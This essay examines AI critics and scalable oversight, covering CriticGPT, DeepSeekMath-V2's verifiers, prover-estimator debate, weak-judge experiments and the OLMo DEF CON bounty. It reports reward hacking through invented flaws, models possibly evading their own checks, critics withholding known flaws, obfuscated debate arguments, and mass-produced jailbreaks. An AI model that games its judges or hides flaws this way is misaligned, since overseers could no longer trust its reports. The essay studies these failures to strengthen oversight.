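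In 2024 McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code using CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. Contractors then compared four critiques of the code without knowing who had written them, and scored whether each critique identified the known bug and whether it included any made-up bugs.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. In one published example, it criticizes a short encryption program for importing a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure one, and for never checking whether anyone has altered a message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of its comments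 describes a bug that isn't there, but they don't say which. Most readers would have to look up how the library works to find out, as a triager would.

Catching more bugs and inventing more bugs went together. For each piece of code, a search procedure compared 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A bigger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers could choose the size of the bonus, but they didn't know which size would be best for training a model. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques partly avoided this trade-off, catching about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while inventing fewer.

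The researchers also ran the critic on answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it found something to criticise, a reviewer who could see the critique marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of flawless answers. The critic probably helped people catch errors the first reviewer had missed. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique. In the other 76% of cases, the complaint was wrong or minor, or the reviewer dismissed a real problem.

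On difficult programming problems, critiques from an early AI model no longer made a significant difference to how often contractors chose the right solution over a wrong one. The contractors had 20 minutes per problem and couldn't run the code.

### Critics since 2025

OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a whole project and run its code. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped a GPT-5 reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the trained reviewer's comments. This is a rough estimate of the share of comments that are right, since a programmer may change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment.

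The share is 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's Codex model and 53% for human code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to get round its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues think this hasn't happened so far, but say there is no clean way to measure it directly.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem of AI inventing flaws in mathematical proofs. They trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it for matching an expert's score, so it could earn the full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 and making up the problems.

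They therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's critiques. It checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

correct format × accuracy of the score × quality of the critique,

so it could no longer earn much with a made-up critique. The average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself awarded those quality ratings, and the verifier had trained to please it. New ratings from experts would be stronger evidence.

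Another way to judge a critique is to follow its advice and check the result. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique also passes a check for relevance. They need the relevance check because a strong model can fix its own mistake even after useless advice. They also need the correct answer, which a developer overseeing new work usually won't have.

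### Is judging a critique easier than writing one?

Wen and colleagues tested their conjecture on 32 graduates, using 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered a question. Others read two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own. At the next level, a participant also read two of these critiques before answering.

Accuracy rose at every level, but participants at the higher levels could also draw on more of other people's work. A critique of two critiques uses five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and itself. The fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes the same effort.

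| Subject | One answer | Vote among five answers | Vote among critiques, same effort | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The last step improves accuracy over a vote among critiques by at most four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64, and doesn't improve it at all in Chinese reading. In four of the five subjects, participants finished this step one to four minutes faster than an ordinary critique. That is some evidence that the task is easier, though it hardly makes the judge more accurate.

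The experiment also tests judging only indirectly, because a participant scored a point for answering the original question correctly and could do so while ignoring both critiques. No one in the experiment had a reason to write a misleading critique, whereas bounty reporters sometimes have a reason to mislead.

When people judged AI models' work on harder questions, adding more levels of critique eventually stopped helping. On difficult mathematics, people answered 43.8% of questions correctly alone, 68.8% after reading a large model's answers, and 70.3% after also reading its critiques of those answers. Accuracy fell to 65.6% when they also read critiques of the critiques. This extra level also lowered accuracy when people judged a smaller model's work in mathematics and English. AI models did poorly when they had to write the higher-level critiques themselves.

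Shao and colleagues agree that checking a claimed problem is easier than finding one, and they add that models learn to do it from fewer examples. They relied on this to replace human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Several verifiers criticise each proof, several meta-verifier runs vote on each critique that reports a problem, and the proof gets a low score only if enough critiques survive. They say the labels matched experts' judgement well when they checked, but a mistake shared by most runs would survive the vote.

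### Debate, and arguments too long to check

Critiques often fail to settle a question because the work's author can reply. In an AI debate, two models argue and a judge decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the author responds by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, without having to understand the whole change.

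This works if the critic knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many about physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a false argument whose error neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of those statements must be false, but can't say which without narrowing down where the factors are. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains an error that is hard to locate. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably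 isn't.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick, since factoring is clearly harder than testing whether a number is prime. They couldn't find a similar warning sign in the physics debates. Random checks don't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge examines 20, the judge will miss the error 98% of the time.

The debate rules already dealt with several simpler kinds of cheating. A debater could catch an opponent changing the meaning of an earlier statement by questioning a saved copy of the opponent that hadn't seen the later debate. Debaters also had to give up a little of their score to choose which part of an argument to pursue, similar to the staked appeals in audit contests. Neither rule helps when the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is.

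Debaters can't always avoid obfuscation by writing everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is far too long to produce. A 2024 protocol that Brown-Cohen worked on avoids obfuscation, but it requires the long version. For the code change, the author would have to supply documentation that already answered every plausible criticism.

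### What prover-estimator debate proves

In the version of debate proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. If the prover can't identify a wrong probability, the estimator wins. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by hiding an error where nobody can find it, because it also can't show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced.

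The researchers prove that, under this protocol, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can split its claim into solvable parts in a stable way. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, whether or not the argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that requires 100 independent steps to hold is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the chance that they all hold to about 37%. If many overlapping tests support the same conclusion instead, it can remain well supported even when there is some doubt about each test.

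A true claim loses if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable when accepting bad work would be dangerous. A bug bounty requires the critic to show the flaw, but here the critic can defeat sound work by expressing slight doubt about every part of it.

The proof assumes that human answers to the smallest questions are correct. It shows what well-chosen strategies can achieve, but doesn't show that training would produce debaters who use them. An earlier version contained an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they co-wrote the July 2026 version.

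### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of debate. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the solver.

In three of the five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those pairings. The critic made no difference in the other two.

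In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when given a critique. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Because the same two pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge that checked its claims, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

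In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time with and without the rebuttals that followed the critic's opening statement. A developer could save money by asking for one critique and then having the judge check it. Microsoft's MDASH has a similar checking step, running a test where it can after its agents debate a code flaw.

### The OLMo bounty

A good test case for a software bug makes the program fail nearly every time, but a language model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the next ten times, so a single transcript is weak evidence of a flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty for language model flaws at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and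 the UL Research Institutes judged the reports and paid out $7,400.

The panel asked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted OLMo's documentation. The organisers wrote documentation with deliberately ambitious claims, because nobody can say that a model has failed without a statement of what it is for. One participant noticed that the documentation seemed to include legal advice among the model's uses, and showed that OLMo sometimes gave false advice. The panel changed the documentation to exclude that use.

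The panel sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, most often because they gave one more example of a known weakness. A single bad answer might only reflect the model's known failure rate. On the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and a $500 reward for showing a systematic failure. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to collect $50 for each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying the $50 reward for them. One security engineer found this frustrating, but he stayed, learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350 in all.

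Instead of a reproducer, each report contained a set of prompts with their outputs and an argument that these broke a documented promise. The event's software also logged every prompt, including the ones that didn't work. Such a log shows when someone has tried 1,000 prompts on a model that fails on 1% of them, collected about ten failures and presented them as a pattern. In several cases the panel's spot checks showed that a report's argument didn't match its data, and McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system to keep out people who send such reports.

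Some later bounties specify how often a failure has to happen for a report to qualify. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of text that hijacks an AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A triager needs a fair number of attempts to check this. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts, but less than a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100.

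OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that made the model answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. This is stricter than requiring an answer to a single question, since a prompt that worked 90% of the time on each question, independently, would get all ten answered only 35% of the time.

These thresholds measure how reliably an attack works, not how severe it is. An attack that works on one agent in ten would fall short of OpenAI's 50% threshold, but someone who tried it on ten people's agents would have a 65% chance of hijacking at least one.

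### Does judging cost less than finding?

A person or a weaker AI might use a stronger AI's criticism the way triagers use bug reports from strangers. But triage works only to the extent that judging a report takes less effort than finding the flaw, judges can expose false reports, penalties deter people from submitting them, and somebody corrects the judges' mistakes.

Judging a flaw report is quick mainly because triagers can run a reproducer, but they also spend time on false reports. If finding a flaw takes 20 hours and judging a report takes an hour and a half, getting a real flaw from reports takes less time than finding one directly only if more than 7.5% of the reports are real. The share at curl in 2025 was not that high.

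AI oversight has the same advantage when the work is code. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a small fraction of the computation that the writer had used, and it still caught a large share of the serious problems that people had confirmed. As the reviewer's computation shrank, its performance dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The advantage may disappear when the judge can't run the work. The contractors who couldn't run the competition code got no significant help from critiques, and someone judging a criticism of a business plan may have to repeat most of the critic's research. An AI judge can repeat that research at little expense, but it is useful only if its judgments are reliable.

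### Can judges expose false critiques?

A triager can refuse to consider a bug report until it comes with a working reproducer. Reporters can fake evidence, as in curl's false reports, but a fake reproducer fails when somebody runs it. An overseer can also demand a working reproducer from an AI that criticises code. For most other work, the critic can at best point to the passage it objects to, and the judge must decide whether the objection is right.

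People find it hard to judge critiques. The contractors who compared critiques for McAleese and colleagues often disagreed about which was better overall, and agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. AI judges have similar trouble. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four AI judges agreed about how similar two critiques of a photograph were but differed on which was more useful. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 judge the same set of responses, which came from five models that had received criticism. Switching judges moved three of the five models into a different category of behaviour and could change whether criticism seemed to help.

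A critic may be right that a long argument contains an error but be unable to say where. A triager would close that report. If an overseer also dismisses such complaints, it will let obfuscated arguments through. If it accepts them, it must also accept the same complaint about sound work, unless the author can offer a more robust argument.

### Do penalties work on an AI critic?

Penalties deter reporters who want to keep their accounts, but others can open new ones. An AI critic can't do that, and a developer who retrains it changes every copy at once. Training also makes penalised behaviour less likely whether or not the critic cares about its reputation.

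The penalty still depends on the judge. Suppose a critic earns one point when the judge accepts a critique, loses F points when the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the judge accepts an invented flaw with probability a, inventing flaws stops paying when

F > a ÷ (1 − a).

If the judge wrongly rejects real flaws with probability b, reporting them pays only while

F < (1 − b) ÷ b.

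If a judge accepts 40% of invented flaws and rejects 20% of real ones, a wide range of penalties works, from about 0.7 to 4 points. Above 4 points, the critic would do best to report nothing, even when it is certain that a flaw is real. In principle, some penalty works for any judge that accepts real flaws more often than invented ones.

That result is encouraging for weak judges, but a varies because some false claims are more convincing than others. Training rewards whichever ones the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a certain kind of invented flaw 85% of the time and real flaws 80% of the time, no penalty will discourage that invention without also discouraging true reports. Shao and colleagues' first verifier shows how easily a reward can leave such a gap. Bounty reporters also look for these gaps, but each reporter has to find them separately.

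### Who corrects the judge?

When triagers dismiss a real flaw, the correction usually comes from another reporter, an attacker, MITRE or the press. These corrections are slow and miss many errors, but they don't depend on the original triagers changing their minds.

An AI critic inside a company has no outside appeal unless the developer provides one. Elasky and colleagues' result on rebuttals suggests that letting the critic argue longer with the same judge isn't a good substitute. In the OLMo bounty, volunteers helped participants put their case to the panel, but the panel came from the model's developer and a partner in its safety programme, so that wasn't an outside appeal either.

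Uncorrected mistakes also do more harm in training than in bug bounty triage. A triager who wrongly closes a report leaves one flaw unfixed, but a judge that wrongly approves an AI's answer during training rewards the reasoning behind it, which the model may repeat in other work. A developer could reduce this risk by having outside experts review a random sample of verdicts, including cases where the critic found nothing.

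### What developers can do that bounty programmes can't

AI developers can reply that they need fewer of these safeguards because they control their critics. A bounty programme can't test or retrain the strangers who send it reports. Developers can show a critic thousands of planted errors, have the judge assess the same critique in different wordings, question saved copies of the models and retrain any that fail. Before using a pair of models, they can also check, as Elasky and colleagues propose, whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

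Much of this reply is right. Control over an AI critic is a better basis for penalties than accounts that people can abandon, and repeated testing measures error rates much more precisely. A test with 20 planted flaws leaves a triager's error rate very uncertain, but if an AI judge wrongly rejects 200 of 2,000 valid critiques, its true error rate on such critiques is probably between about 9% and 11%.

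Planted errors measure a critic precisely, but only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which its score on those bugs alone would not have shown. Planted errors also can't show whether a critic recognises other flaws without reporting them, as Saunders and colleagues suspected their models did.

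A developer's control over its AI critic also has a drawback. The developer decides what the critic looks for and who sees the results, and it may have a commercial interest in a critic that finds little. Vasily Kravets, by contrast, could publish the Steam flaw after two rejections because he didn't work for Valve. Developers could make the review more independent by paying outsiders to test both the models and their critics. At DEF CON, participants chose what to look for while the organisers logged every attempt, and the participants found jailbreaks that OLMo's safety programme had not accounted for.
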